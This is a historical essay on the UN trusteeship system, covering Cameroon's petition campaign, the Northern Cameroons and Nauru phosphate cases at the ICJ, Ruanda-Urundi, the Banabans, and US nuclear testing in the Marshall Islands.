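Historians disagree about how much the UN contributed. In *Voices from Tanganyika*, Lohrmann (2008) treats Tanganyika's trust status as a decisive factor in when and how it became independent. He also describes how Africans used petitions and visiting missions for their own ends. Microform Digital, a publisher of historical records, calls the effect of international supervision debatable because Britain ran Tanganyika much as it ran Uganda and Kenya.

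Uganda and Kenya had no UN missions and became independent in 1962 and 1963, so UN supervision probably did not advance Tanganyika's independence by many years. Supervision did give TANU a platform that Ugandan and Kenyan nationalists lacked, and setting a date of 1961 for Tanganyika may have made later dates harder to defend for the other two countries.

### The flood of petitions from Cameroon

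People in French Cameroon used the right of petition more than those in any other territory. The Union des Populations du Cameroun (UPC), a nationalist party founded in 1948, wanted independence and reunification with the British Cameroons. Its leader, Ruben Um Nyobè, presented these demands to the Fourth Committee in 1952. The UPC's local branches also encouraged people to write to the UN themselves.

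In May 1955, demonstrations and clashes with the police left at least two dozen people dead. France banned the UPC on 13 July, and Britain banned it in the British Cameroons two years later. The party's members went into hiding, exile or armed revolt, and petitions became one of the few peaceful means they had left.

The United Nations' *Article 87*, in its volume for the late 1950s, counts the petitions that the Trusteeship Council had dealt with by August 1959:

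| Territory concerned | Specific complaints | General or anonymous petitions |
|---|---|---|
| French Cameroon | 1,519 | 1,457 |
| Both Cameroons together | 195 | 10,236 |
| All trust territories, including these | 3,956 | 12,276 |

More than four-fifths of all petitions therefore concerned French Cameroon, either alone or together with the British Cameroons. Many covered the same events, so the figures are a better measure of the campaign's scale than of the number of separate abuses.

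In July 1957 the Council set up a committee of two members to sort the incoming mail. Over the next two years it classified 13,639 communications and treated more than 11,700 of them as petitions on general problems. When many concerned the same problem, it summarized them in a single document. This saved work, but petitioners who had expected an answer to their own letter were only listed there by name.

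The committee also reviewed 1,131 older petitions, nearly all of them from French Cameroon. It kept 173 for individual examination and found 547 inadmissible under the rule excluding disputes that belonged in local courts. The rule made sense for ordinary lawsuits but was much harder to justify when petitioners were complaining about political arrests and the courts belonged to the government that had arrested them.

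France and Britain also refused to answer petitions from the UPC. In December 1957 Britain wrote that it would not recognize any petition from UPC members dated after 30 May of that year. France said it could not consider documents from an illegal organization. The Standing Committee would not examine petitions without the two governments' observations, so 82 petitions were still unexamined and another 28 only partly examined at the Council's session in early 1958. The Council only reported the matter to the General Assembly. An administering authority could thus ban a party and then use the ban to avoid answering complaints about it.

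Hearings also became harder to get. The Council received 15 requests between 1957 and August 1959 and rejected four, all about French Cameroon. Members who opposed three of these requests in November 1958 argued that the petitioners had already spoken at length to the Fourth Committee and could do so again. Two of the requests failed by seven votes to six.

Meanwhile, French troops were fighting the UPC in the southwest. From late 1957 they forced villagers into guarded settlements to cut the rebels off from food and support. A French patrol killed Um Nyobè on 13 September 1958.

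A visiting mission under Benjamin Gerig arrived a few weeks later and spent 23 days in French Cameroon. It concluded that the territory could become independent on 1 January 1960 without new elections first. Exiled UPC leaders asked the General Assembly for an amnesty and UN-supervised elections before independence. In March 1959 the Assembly instead accepted the mission's advice and only expressed hope that elections would be held soon after independence.

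The General Assembly had insisted on elections in French Togoland a year earlier. It did not do so in Cameroon, where the legislature wanted independence, France had set a firm date, and the UN's own mission had reported favorably. Many delegates also did not want to delay the end of colonial rule. But the legislature had been elected in December 1956, when the UPC was already illegal, so by not requiring new elections the UN gave up its best chance to bring the party back into legal politics.

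After independence, the Council dropped 95 specific petitions and 1,948 general ones about French Cameroon without examining them. The war continued, and French officers helped the new government. Estimates of the death toll are in the tens of thousands. In 2025, French president Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that France had fought a war in Cameroon before and after independence.

### The Northern Cameroons case

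Britain's part of Cameroon voted in February 1961 on whether to join Nigeria or the Republic of Cameroon. The south chose Cameroon, while about 60 percent of voters in the north chose Nigeria. The General Assembly accepted both results that April.

The government of Cameroon objected to the result in the north. It claimed that Britain had distorted the vote by governing the Northern Cameroons as part of Nigeria when it should have administered the territory separately. On 30 May 1961, two days before the territory joined Nigeria, Cameroon sued Britain at the International Court of Justice. It asked for a declaration that Britain had violated the trusteeship agreement, but not for damages or the return of the territory.

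In the *Case concerning the Northern Cameroons* (1963), the International Court of Justice declined to decide the complaint. The trusteeship had ended, and the judges could not reverse the Assembly's decision to end it. A ruling on Britain's past conduct would therefore have had no practical effect on anyone's rights or duties, and the judges considered such a ruling outside a court's proper function.

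The vote was ten to five. Philip Jessup, who later dissented strongly in the South West Africa case, said he entirely agreed with the reasoning, according to a summary by the International Court of Justice. His two positions are compatible because South Africa was still governing South West Africa, and a judgment could have specified what it had to change.

Still, under this decision Cameroon could have sued only between September 1960, when it joined the UN, and the end of the trusteeship over the north less than nine months later. The court took two and a half years to rule. If a court will not judge a trustee's conduct after the trust has ended, the trustee has little reason to worry about what it does in the final months.

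In January 1962 the Trusteeship Council decided not to consider the remaining petitions about the British Cameroons because the territory had left the trusteeship system.

### Ruanda-Urundi

Belgium governed the kingdoms of Ruanda and Urundi through their kings and chiefs. Between the wars it had removed most Hutu chiefs and relied on the Tutsi, about one-seventh of the population, whom Belgian officials considered natural rulers. It also recorded each person's group on identity papers. UN missions criticized the slow pace of political reform, and from 1952 Belgium introduced advisory councils, which Tutsi chiefs still dominated.

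In March 1957 nine Hutu intellectuals in Ruanda published the Bahutu Manifesto, which attacked the Tutsi monopoly on political power, land and education. That year's UN visiting mission spent 22 days in Ruanda-Urundi. The first version of its report included the manifesto as an annex (UN Trusteeship Council, 1957), so the UN had a written warning two years before the violence.

In *Race, Violence and Independence*, Mayersen faults the mission for recommending only more education, with what an earlier scholar called "almost ridiculous optimism," and for not dealing with the dispute over land. Hutu and Tutsi leaders still used moderate language at the time, and Mayersen thinks a peaceful compromise was possible.

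Violence broke out in Ruanda in November 1959, after Tutsi youths attacked a Hutu sub-chief. Hutu crowds burned thousands of Tutsi homes, and supporters of the king killed Hutu leaders in return. The Trusteeship Council told its next mission, led by Mason Sears, to investigate the causes. The mission spent 30 days in the territory in early 1960.

It reported that Tutsi had held almost all the posts of chief and sub-chief in Ruanda on 1 November 1959, and that Hutu held a larger share by 1 March. When the UN Trusteeship Council discussed the report, the Soviet delegate suggested that Belgium had changed sides once Tutsi leaders demanded independence. There was a good deal of truth in this. Colonel Guy Logiest, the Belgian officer in charge of Ruanda, replaced Tutsi chiefs with Hutu and later wrote openly about his support for the Hutu parties. But the Soviet delegate left out the Hutu leaders'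 grievances, which the manifesto had set out before Belgium changed its policy.

The mission urged reconciliation before any elections. Belgium went ahead with local elections in the summer of 1960, which the main Hutu party won, and set up a provisional government in October. In December the General Assembly's *Question of the future of Ruanda-Urundi* noted Belgium's plan for national elections early in 1961. It asked Belgium to postpone them, grant an amnesty and hold a conference of the parties first.

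On 28 January 1961 Hutu leaders abolished the monarchy and declared a republic, and the Belgian administration let them. A UN commission in the territory reported in March that one oppressive system had replaced another. In September the UN supervised elections, which the Hutu leaders' party won by a wide margin, and a referendum in which voters rejected the monarchy. These votes gave the new government a popular mandate but no reason to share power with the Tutsi.

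The UN had sent missions, read the petitions, described the danger accurately by 1961 and recommended sensible measures, but Belgium controlled the police and the administration. The Assembly could have refused to end the trusteeship, but that would have kept Belgium in charge when most members wanted it to leave. In June 1962 the Assembly agreed to independence for Rwanda and Burundi on 1 July.

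## Phosphate mining in Nauru and the case against Australia

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometers that had some 2,000 inhabitants in 1922. Phosphate, a raw material for fertilizer, lay under about four-fifths of it. Australia governed the island under the League and then the UN, on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand. The three governments also owned the mines and supplied their own farmers with phosphate at cost, although a trustee normally may not profit from trust property. Nauru sued Australia in 1989 for the damage the mining had done.

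### Cheap phosphate for farmers

The three governments signed their agreement on 2 July 1919, almost eighteen months before the League Council issued the mandate. Under the Australian Government's *Nauru Island Agreement* (1919), each appointed one member of a board, the British Phosphate Commissioners, which held title to the deposits. The governments then bought out the company that had mined the island under a German concession. They paid £3.5 million and recovered it, with interest, from phosphate sales.

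The commissioners had to supply phosphate to the three countries at a price that covered their costs, including the cost of governing Nauru. Britain and Australia could each take 42 percent of the output and New Zealand 16 percent. Other countries could buy only what was left, at the best price the commissioners could get. Because Nauru was a class C mandate, other countries had no guarantee of equal trade there. *Nauru Island*, a New Zealand press report from August 1919, assured farmers they would get fertilizer without paying "a scarcity price."

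The agreement did not mention payments to Nauruans. The fullest account of how it worked is in the written case that the Republic of Nauru (1990) submitted to the ICJ, which is one side's pleading but quotes extensively from the governments' own records. In one record, a secretary to the Australian delegation in Paris valued the deposits at £400 million. In another, the British government asked New Zealand to keep the agreement confidential until the question of mandates was settled.

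A local law of 1921 gave landowners a lump sum of £20 an acre and a royalty of threepence a ton, of which a penny went into a trust fund. In 1927 the payments rose to £40 an acre and sevenpence-halfpenny a ton, but the commissioners gained the right to lease any phosphate land they wanted and dig to any depth. In 1939 the commissioners exported 932,100 tons, which earned the Nauruans about £29,000 at the 1927 rate.

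Mining left a field of coral pinnacles, four or five meters high and too close together to walk through easily. According to Nauru's pleading, German law required the miner to restore the surface or compensate the owner, but the new administration repealed the German laws in 1922. In 1925 the first Australian administrator, Thomas Griffiths, tried to limit the depth of mining to 20 feet to make the land easier to reclaim. The commissioners objected, and the Australian government disallowed his ordinance.

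### Questions in Geneva and New York

In 1922 the Permanent Mandates Commission warned the League Council that Nauru's wealth and small population might tempt the mandatory to put mining before the people's interests. The next year it declared that a mandatory should not set up a business in a mandated territory and credit the profits to its own budget.

This principle did not quite fit Nauru, because a business that sells at cost has little profit to credit to anyone's budget. The benefit went to farmers as cheap fertilizer. France pointed this out in the 1930s and called the arrangement an indirect subsidy, but it had its own reason to complain, because the commissioners had stopped buying from Makatea, a French island in the Pacific where phosphate sold at the world price.

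From 1935 the Mandates Commission asked what would happen to the land. Australia's representative said there was "apparently" no obligation to make it fit for cultivation before returning it. William Rappard doubted that the inhabitants could live on coconuts. In 1937 the representative reassured the members that the deposits would last 300 years. The estimate fell to 230 or 240 years in 1938 and to 80 to 100 in 1939. The members noticed the change but had no way to check the figures.

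Japan occupied Nauru in 1942 and deported about two-thirds of the Nauruans to Truk, an island in Micronesia. The survivors came home on 31 January 1946. About a third of all Nauruans had died during the war. The commissioners lent £200,000 for new public works and another £200,000 for houses, but recovered both loans through a charge on each ton of phosphate exported, so Nauru's own phosphate paid for the rebuilding.

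According to the Republic of Nauru, the ministers concerned thought in September 1947 that it would be better to have no trusteeship agreement than to endanger the phosphate arrangements. But the debate at the UN hardly touched on prices. The UN approved a trusteeship agreement that November, and the 1919 agreement stayed in force.

The first UN visiting mission to Nauru, in 1950, found that the commissioners dominated the economy and were almost independent of the administrator. The Trusteeship Council repeatedly asked the commissioners for their accounts, but they never supplied full ones. They argued that Nauru and nearby Ocean Island were a single enterprise and that they could not separate the figures.

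### What the Nauruans received, and what they lost

By the early 1960s the commissioners were exporting more than 1.5 million tons a year. When Nauruan leaders negotiated over royalties in November 1963, the commissioners refused to let them bring an independent economic adviser. The commissioners offered a 30 percent increase, but the Nauruans asked for 50 percent, which came to 4 shillings a ton. They got it so easily that they decided to try again.

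The Trusteeship Council then recommended that the Nauruans have an adviser. With an adviser, they asked for £1 a ton, and the Australian government offered 7 shillings. The Nauruans came down to 14 shillings and 8 pence. They calculated this by taking the 25 shillings and 8 pence that the commissioners were paying on Ocean Island and subtracting 11 shillings for the cost of governing Nauru. The two sides settled on 13 shillings and 6 pence for 1965.

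| Royalty per ton | Who proposed it | Yearly total on 1.5 million tons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 shillings | Nauruans without an adviser, 1963 | £300,000 |
| 7 shillings | Australia, 1964 | £525,000 |
| 13 shillings 6 pence | Agreed rate for 1965 | £1,012,500 |
| 14 shillings 8 pence | Nauruans' reduced demand | £1,100,000 |
| £1 | Nauruans with an adviser, 1964 | £1,500,000 |

Independent advice, and the pressure that came with it, was therefore worth about £700,000 a year to the Nauruans.

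Even £1 a ton was less than the full value of the phosphate. The Nauruans argued that they should receive the whole difference between the world price and the cost of production, with a normal profit for the miner counted as part of that cost. Australia rejected this principle.

That difference is hard to calculate because the accounts were secret, but it can be roughly estimated for 1966. The royalty that year was 17 shillings and 6 pence (A$1.75) a ton, and administration cost about A$1.10 a ton. If mining and loading cost another A$4 to A$5, the phosphate supplied to farmers cost about A$7 to A$8 a ton before shipping. In 1967 the three governments agreed to pay about A$11 a ton, which was much closer to a market price. On these assumptions, the Nauruans lost A$3 to A$4 a ton, or roughly A$5 million to A$6 million a year, while receiving about A$2.6 million in royalties. The estimate depends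 heavily on the cost of mining, and a lower cost would mean a larger loss.

### The plan to move the Nauruans

The faster the commissioners mined, the sooner Nauru would become uninhabitable. By 1962 the estimated life of the deposits had fallen to less than 30 years. For more than a decade, UN visiting missions had treated resettlement as the likely answer. The 1962 mission wrote that even a layman could see that restoring the land would cost too much, a conclusion Australian government scientists had reached in 1954.

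In 1960 Australia offered to settle the Nauruans in Australia in stages over at least 30 years. Their leaders refused because they wanted to remain a separate people. In 1963 Australia proposed Curtis Island, off Queensland, where the Nauruans would become Australian citizens and manage their local affairs. Hammer DeRoburt, the Nauruans' elected head chief, wanted much more self-government. Nauru later said it had never asked for full sovereignty over Curtis Island, although a 1965 General Assembly resolution recorded that it had. Australia would not give up sovereignty over any part of its territory, and in 1964 the Nauruans ended the talks, writing that they would remain on Nauru.

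The Nauruans now needed the mined land back. An expert committee under G. I. Davey, an Australian engineer, reported in 1966 that partial restoration was feasible. It proposed a water supply, a new airport, about 500 acres of land for housing and public use, and 1,120 acres of planting, at a cost of A$31 million. The Nauruans wanted full restoration. They put the cost at A$91 million and asked the three governments to share it in proportion to the benefits each government had received from mining.

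The General Assembly supported the Nauruans twice. In December 1966 it recommended that the administering authority restore the island "irrespective of the cost involved." But in 1967, when Liberia proposed a Trusteeship Council resolution making the administering authority responsible for the land already mined, the Council rejected it by five votes to two, with three of the five cast by the governments that would have had to pay.

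### Buying the mines

DeRoburt wanted Nauru to own the phosphate industry, with the commissioners at most running it for a fee. The three governments offered half the proceeds, then 75 percent, then 87.5 percent. They finally gave up the deposits in return for a guaranteed supply of two million tons a year.

The agreement of 14 November 1967 gave the Nauruans control of phosphate mining, the island's only major source of income, but required them to buy the commissioners' equipment and buildings on the island. The price was A$21 million, payable over three years with 6 percent interest on the unpaid balance. The Nauruans had not received the net proceeds of mining before July 1967, and they had to pay for the purchase out of future sales.

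The agreement did not settle who should restore the land already mined. The three governments had proposed a clause stating that the new financial terms covered rehabilitation, but DeRoburt's delegation would not accept it, and the final text left it out. On 22 November DeRoburt told the Trusteeship Council that the three governments should restore the land mined before 1 July 1967, about a third of the island, and that Nauru would continue to seek a just settlement. He accepted Nauru's responsibility for land mined after that date.

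Nauru became independent on 31 January 1968, the anniversary of the return from Truk. A year later Australia's foreign minister wrote to DeRoburt, now president, that the terms had been generous enough to pay for rehabilitation. Australia held this position for the next 20 years.

### Nauru v. Australia

In December 1986 Nauru appointed a commission of inquiry under Christopher Weeramantry, a Sri Lankan law professor at Monash University. The commission produced a ten-volume report in 1988. That year Nauru, which was not a UN member, joined the ICJ's statute and accepted the court's jurisdiction. It filed its case on 19 May 1989.

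Nauru accused Australia of violating the trusteeship agreement, the UN Charter, and the Nauruans' rights to self-determination and to their natural resources. It sent the judges a survey of the law of trusts in different countries. It also claimed Australia's share of the commissioners' overseas assets, which the three governments had divided among themselves in 1987.

Australia argued that the International Court of Justice should not hear the case. The court addressed Australia's objections in turn in its judgment of 26 June 1992, *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)*. The court's summary, *Case Concerning Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru (Nauru v. Australia)* (1992), lists the votes.

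| Australia's objection | The court's answer | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| The parties had agreed to settle the dispute by other means | Rejected: the two states had made no such agreement after independence | Unanimous |
| Nauruan leaders had waived the claim in 1967 | Rejected: they never clearly gave it up | 12–1 |
| The end of the trusteeship had discharged Australia | Rejected: everyone knew that the dispute was unresolved | 12–1 |
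| Nauru had waited too long | Rejected: its presidents had kept raising the matter | 12–1 |
| Nauru had acted inconsistently and in bad faith | Rejected: it had not abused the court's process | 12–1 |
| Britain and New Zealand were absent | Rejected: the court could judge Australia's conduct alone | 9–4 |
| The claim to overseas assets was new | Upheld: it was not part of the original application | Unanimous |

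Australia's argument that Nauru had waived its claim relied mainly on a speech DeRoburt gave at the UN on 6 December 1967. He said that Nauru was already setting aside money to restore land and had the resources to sustain its independence, which sounds like an acceptance of the cost. But two weeks earlier he had plainly stated the opposite, and the records of the 1967 negotiations showed that the governments knew the Nauruans would maintain their claim.

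The objection about the end of the trusteeship was more difficult, because in the *Northern Cameroons* case of 1963 the International Court of Justice had refused to judge a former trustee's conduct. In 1992 the judges conceded that the earlier decision might cast doubt on such a claim, but they did not settle the general question. They relied on events at the UN in 1967, when DeRoburt had put the dispute on record, other delegates had mentioned it, and the three governments had not responded. The court therefore would not treat the Assembly's resolution as releasing those governments from the claim. A people whose leaders had kept quiet to avoid delaying independence might have lost the claim.

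Delay could also have defeated Nauru's claim. After Australia refused the claim in 1969, Nauru did not renew it in writing until 1983. The court accepted that DeRoburt had raised the matter in person in the meantime, but promised to ensure that the delay did not disadvantage Australia in the later proceedings.

The judges divided most sharply over whether the case could proceed without Britain and New Zealand. The trusteeship agreement had made all three governments the administering authority, and Australia argued that a judgment against one would in effect be a judgment against all. The majority held that the authority was not a legal person separate from its members. Australia had appointed every administrator and had full powers to make laws for Nauru, so the court could assess its conduct without first deciding whether the others were responsible. The majority left open whether Australia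 would have to pay for all the damage or only a share. The four dissenters, including President Robert Jennings, thought the three governments' obligations were too closely connected to separate.

The majority's answer seems right. If joint administration prevented a lawsuit against any one administrator, governments could escape a court by governing a territory together.

### The settlement of 1993

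The parties never argued the merits before the judges. Australia's prime minister, Paul Keating, and Nauru's president, Bernard Dowiyogo, signed a settlement on 10 August 1993, and the court closed the case that September. Australia agreed to pay A$107 million without admitting responsibility. It would pay A$57 million within a year and the other A$50 million, for rehabilitation and development, at A$2.5 million a year for 20 years, adjusted for inflation. Britain and New Zealand contributed A$12 million each toward Australia's costs.

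The total was larger than the A$91 million the Nauruans had asked for in 1966, but Australian consumer prices had risen roughly sevenfold since then, so in real terms Nauru received about a sixth of its original estimate. By settling, Nauru avoided the risk of losing and the years it would have taken to prove what the land and phosphate were worth.

No court decided whether Australia had violated its trust. The 1992 judgment established that a former trust territory could sue its administering authority over damage done before independence, at least when the territory had clearly preserved its claim. It left open whether selling phosphate at cost was unlawful and whether a trustee must restore land it has mined.

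### The Banabans of Ocean Island

The people of Ocean Island, also called Banaba, had already sued in an English court. The island lies about 270 kilometers east of Nauru, and the same commissioners mined it, but it was a British colony, not a mandate. In 1931 colonial officials leased land to the commissioners against the owners' wishes. After the Second World War, Britain moved the Banabans to Rabi, an island in Fiji, while the mining continued.

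The Banabans argued that the British Crown had been their trustee and had let the commissioners have the phosphate too cheaply. Under the mining legislation, officials would hold certain payments "in trust" for them. Sir Robert Megarry, the judge in *Tito v. Waddell (No. 2)*, heard the case for months and visited the island.

The Law Reports (1977) show that Megarry decided the case by distinguishing two kinds of trust. Courts can enforce an ordinary trust, or trust "in the lower sense", but not a trust "in the higher sense", which is a duty of government. Megarry held that the Crown's duties to the Banabans were of the higher kind, so its failure to get them a better price gave them no legal claim. *Banabans fail*, a newspaper law report, records that he rejected their claims to the disputed royalties.

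The Banabans won on a smaller point. In 1913, the private company then mining the island had promised to replant land it had finished mining. Megarry held that this promise also bound the commissioners, who had taken over the company's rights, and that they had broken it. But he awarded little money, because the Banabans by then lived in Fiji and he doubted that they would spend it on replanting. He criticized the way officials had treated the Banabans and asked the government to consider what it owed them. Britain, Australia and New Zealand later gave them A$10 million without accepting liability.

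Megarry's "higher" trust resembles the "moral ideal" that the ICJ had described in 1966, since both recognized a duty but gave its supposed beneficiaries no way to enforce it. Nauru had two advantages over the Banabans. Australia had accepted its duties in an international agreement, and in 1968 Nauru had become a state that could go to an international court. If the Nauruans had given up independence and moved to Curtis Island as Australian citizens, they probably could not have gone to such a court.

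### Nauru in 2025 and 2026

Independent Nauru also mined its land without restoring it. By 1990 it had extracted almost as much phosphate as the commissioners took before July 1967, about 41 million tonnes. Its trust funds once held more than A$1 billion, but successive governments lost most of this through overspending, borrowing and bad investments. The main deposits ran out in the 2000s. Australia's responsibility for the earlier damage does not explain the loss of the trust money, although Australia had given Nauruans little experience of managing the industry before they took it over.

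Australia remains Nauru's main source of money. From 2001 to 2008, and again from 2012, it paid Nauru to hold asylum seekers. Under a treaty signed in December 2024, it is providing A$100 million in budget support over five years and A$40 million for policing and security. In return, Nauru must get Australia's agreement before other countries become involved in its security, banking or telecommunications. In August 2025 Nauru also agreed to take people without Australian visas whom Australia could not deport or detain indefinitely, and the first of them arrived that October. Australia promised A$408 million at the start of the arrangement and about A$70 million a year after that.

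Mining has left roughly four-fifths of the island barren, and most of its 12,000 people live on the narrow coastal strip, which rising seas threaten. The government wants to move about 90 percent of them to the interior. Before anyone can build there, workers have to clear and level the coral pinnacles, as DeRoburt asked the three governments to do in 1965. To help pay for the move, the government began selling citizenship in February 2025 for at least US$105,000, but it approved only six applications in the first six months.

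## Nuclear testing in the Marshall Islands under US trusteeship

The Marshall Islands, low coral atolls northeast of Nauru, were part of the only UN trust territory designated a strategic area. The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958. The first two tests took place before the trusteeship began. During the other 65, the United States was answerable to the UN for the islanders' health and land.

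### The agreement of 1947

After capturing the islands from Japan, the US military wanted to annex them, but the State Department wanted to avoid open annexation. They compromised by making the islands a "strategic area" under UN trusteeship, because this allowed military use and put the territory under the Security Council, where the United States had a veto.

The trusteeship agreement, which the Security Council approved on 2 April 1947, gave the United States full powers to govern and the right to build bases and station troops. In return, the United States had to promote self-government or independence, protect the inhabitants' health, and protect them "against the loss of their lands and resources."

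Two articles of the trusteeship agreement limited what the UN could do if the United States failed in these duties. Under Article 13, the Charter's rules on reports, petitions and visits applied to the territory, but the United States could close any area for security reasons and decide how far the rules applied there. Under Article 15, nobody could change or end the agreement without American consent. The Soviet Union had wanted the Security Council to have the power to change or end it, but the United States refused.

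In December 1947 the United States informed the Security Council that it had closed Enewetak, an atoll in the northwest of the Marshalls, for nuclear experiments. The trusteeship agreement didn't require it to ask permission.

In March 1949 the Security Council asked the Trusteeship Council to supervise the territory's political, economic, social and educational affairs and report back. The Trusteeship Council could therefore discuss what the tests did to people's health and land, but the military reasons for the tests were a matter for the Security Council.

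### Bikini, Enewetak and the Bravo test

The United States chose Bikini, another northern atoll, as a test site in January 1946, more than a year before the agreement. The UN human rights office's *Addressing the challenges and barriers to the full realization and enjoyment* (2024) gives a history of the tests. American officials asked the Bikinians to leave temporarily "for the good of mankind and to end all world wars," and moved 167 people to Rongerik Atoll in March 1946. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, told President Truman in May that laboratory work could supply more useful information, but the navy exploded two bombs at Bikini in July.

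The Bikinians went hungry on Rongerik. In 1948 the administration moved them to Kwajalein Atoll and then to Kili, an island that had no lagoon to fish in and was less than half the size of Bikini. In 1968 the United States announced that Bikini was habitable, and some of them went home. Doctors later found rising levels of radioactive cesium in their bodies, and in 1978 they had to leave again.

The people of Enewetak went to Ujelang, a smaller atoll. According to the Marshall Islands government, American officials first told them they would be away for three to five years. They returned in 1980. In the meantime the United States had conducted 44 tests at or near their atoll, including one in 1952 that completely destroyed an island.

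The Bravo test at Bikini on 1 March 1954 caused the worst accident. The hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb and two and a half times what its designers expected. The wind carried radioactive coral dust east over inhabited atolls, where children played in it as if it were snow. The dust also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died that September, and the case made Bravo an international scandal.

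The United States took 28 American servicemen off Rongerik the next day. It evacuated the people of Rongelap and Ailinginae on 3 March and those of Utrik on 4 March, by which time many had burns, nausea or a falling blood count. It never evacuated Ailuk, where about 400 people lived. Officials knew that people there would receive more than the permitted dose but judged the effort of moving them "too great" for the likely risk to their health.

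Within days, doctors from the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, began studying the evacuated islanders under Project 4.1, a part of the test program. In 1995, a US presidential advisory committee on radiation experiments reported that it had found no evidence that anyone deliberately exposed the islanders, but it criticized the doctors for mixing treatment with research without making the difference clear to their patients. The Marshallese delegation told the UN Human Rights Council in October 2026 that people had been "experimented on under Project 4.1 without their consent," as quoted in Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026). The committee's criticism of the doctors largely supports this complaint about consent.

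The United States sent the Rongelap people home in 1957, after declaring the atoll "perfectly safe." Officials noted at the time that the islanders' return would supply valuable data on radiation in human beings. Many of the islanders who were children during the Bravo test later developed thyroid tumors. In 1985 the community asked to leave the atoll again because it no longer believed it was safe there.

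The number of people harmed by the tests is disputed. The US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2010 that fallout would cause about 170 additional cancers among some 25,000 Marshallese, less than 2 percent of all cancers in that group. Among people who were on Rongelap and Ailinginae during the Bravo test, it attributed about half of all cancers to fallout. OHCHR's second report on the islands, presented in October 2026, found that the health effects had reached virtually every Marshallese family. The two findings measure different things, since a family can suffer from displacement, miscarriages or fear of contaminated food without having a cancer that can be traced to the tests.

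### The petition of 20 April 1954

Seven weeks after Bravo, eleven Marshallese leaders wrote to the UN. They belonged to the Hold-Over Committee, which acted for the advisory Marshallese Congress between sessions. The eleven included a district judge, several businessmen, a medical practitioner and Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools. Another hundred people signed the letter. The leaders offered to collect more signatures but explained that a ship would need about three months to visit all the atolls.

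The petition's text is in the United States Mission to the United Nations' *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954). The petitioners wrote that they were not repudiating the United States and called its administration "by far the most agreeable one in our memory." But they feared another miscalculation and the loss of more land, which they called "the very life of the people." Japan had taken the best parts of six atolls for its military, and only one island had gone back to its owners. The United States was now keeping Kwajalein Island for its own forces and had taken Bikini and Enewetak for nuclear tests.

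They made two requests. The first was that all tests in the area stop immediately. The second applied only if the tests were absolutely necessary for the good of everyone in the world and could not take place anywhere else. In that case, the petitioners wanted the United States to:

- move people and their valuable possessions to a safe distance before each explosion
- teach everyone in the area safety measures, since the Rongelap people would have avoided much danger had they known not to drink the water
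- set aside enough money to pay for land, houses and other property if people had to leave
- train Marshallese medical staff to detect and prevent radiation injuries

The second request was sensible, since the petitioners could hardly expect the United States to stop testing. But it also let the Council grant part of the petition without deciding whether the tests should continue.

The Secretary-General sent the petition to the American mission on 5 May. The last test of that year's series took place the following week, while the petition was pending. Washington gave the matter more than routine attention. The US State Department's *The United States position regarding the petition of certain Marshall Islands inhabitants* lists 30 letters, telegrams and memoranda, including correspondence with the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

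On 13 July the American representative told the Trusteeship Council that everyone exposed to radiation had recovered, and that the United States controlled no other place where it could have carried out certain tests with less danger. The Council was also assured that nobody would lose their home permanently. The claim about recovery proved wrong when thyroid tumors appeared, and the assurance about homes was already doubtful because the Bikinians had been away for eight years.

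The second assurance was partly true. The United States had been testing smaller bombs in Nevada since 1951, but it kept its largest ones out of the country because of the fallout. The largest bomb it exploded above ground in Nevada was about one two-hundredth as powerful as Bravo. Testing in the Pacific was safer for the world as a whole because fewer people lived there, but it exposed the Marshallese to a danger that the United States would not impose on its own citizens.

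### Three drafts and a vote of nine to three

The Standing Committee on Petitions had three drafts before it. None got a majority there, so all three went to the full Council. Benjamin Gerig, in *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, reported the votes to a State Department colleague:

| Draft | Main proposal | Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Council (for–against–abstaining) |
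|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Stop all tests in the territory | 1–3–2 | 1–9–2 |
| India | Ask the ICJ, through the General Assembly, whether the tests were lawful | 2–3–1 | 2–7–3 on the first two operative paragraphs; 3–7–2 on a shortened version |
| Belgium, France and Britain | Take precautions if the United States considered further tests necessary | 3–3–0 | 9–3–0 |

The Council adopted the third draft on 15 July as Resolution 1082. It recommended that, if the United States considered more tests necessary for world peace and security, it take precautions, including those the petitioners had requested, to ensure that no inhabitants were "again endangered." The resolution also urged prompt and sympathetic action on claims for damages, according to the Australian Associated Press' *United Nations Approve U.S. Atom Experiments in Marshall Islands*. The news agency overstated the resolution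 when it reported that the Council had recommended continuing the tests. The Council left that decision to the United States.

The UN Trusteeship Council's *Fourteenth Session Official Records* list twelve members. OHCHR's 2024 report mistakenly describes the Council of that time as composed of the Security Council's permanent members, which is its membership today. The six states that administered trust territories, including the United States, all voted for Resolution 1082, as did China, El Salvador and Haiti. India, Syria and the Soviet Union voted against it. An American official reported privately that the British, French and Belgian delegates had been "of great assistance."

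The same official praised Dwight Heine, who had signed the petition and attended the meetings in New York, as an effective spokesman for both the islanders and the American administration. Heine's position was awkward because he ran the schools for the government he was complaining about and depended on it for his job.

The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, tried again the next day. He proposed that the Council's annual report include a paragraph stating that the tests had destroyed part of the territory and were incompatible with trusteeship. The Council rejected it by nine votes to one, with two abstentions. The Australian delegate had already called the Soviet draft an attempt to exploit the trusteeship system. The Soviet Union was testing its own hydrogen bombs, which gave some support to his criticism of its motives, but the draft's description of the damage was accurate.

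Tsarapkin also wanted the Council to recommend returning land to the islanders. The American delegate Robert Robbins answered that under American administration there was "no such thing as the alienation of land," although the people of Bikini and Enewetak were still living elsewhere. This amendment failed by six votes to three, with three abstentions.

### Were the tests lawful?

India's proposal would have been harder to dismiss as propaganda. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru had called in April 1954 for both superpowers to suspend testing, and India asked the Council only to let the International Court of Justice (ICJ) consider whether a trustee could test nuclear weapons in a trust territory, not to condemn the United States. After losing the vote, the Indian delegate said India would take the proposal to the General Assembly that autumn, and the State Department began studying how to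 respond. The Assembly never sent the question to the ICJ.

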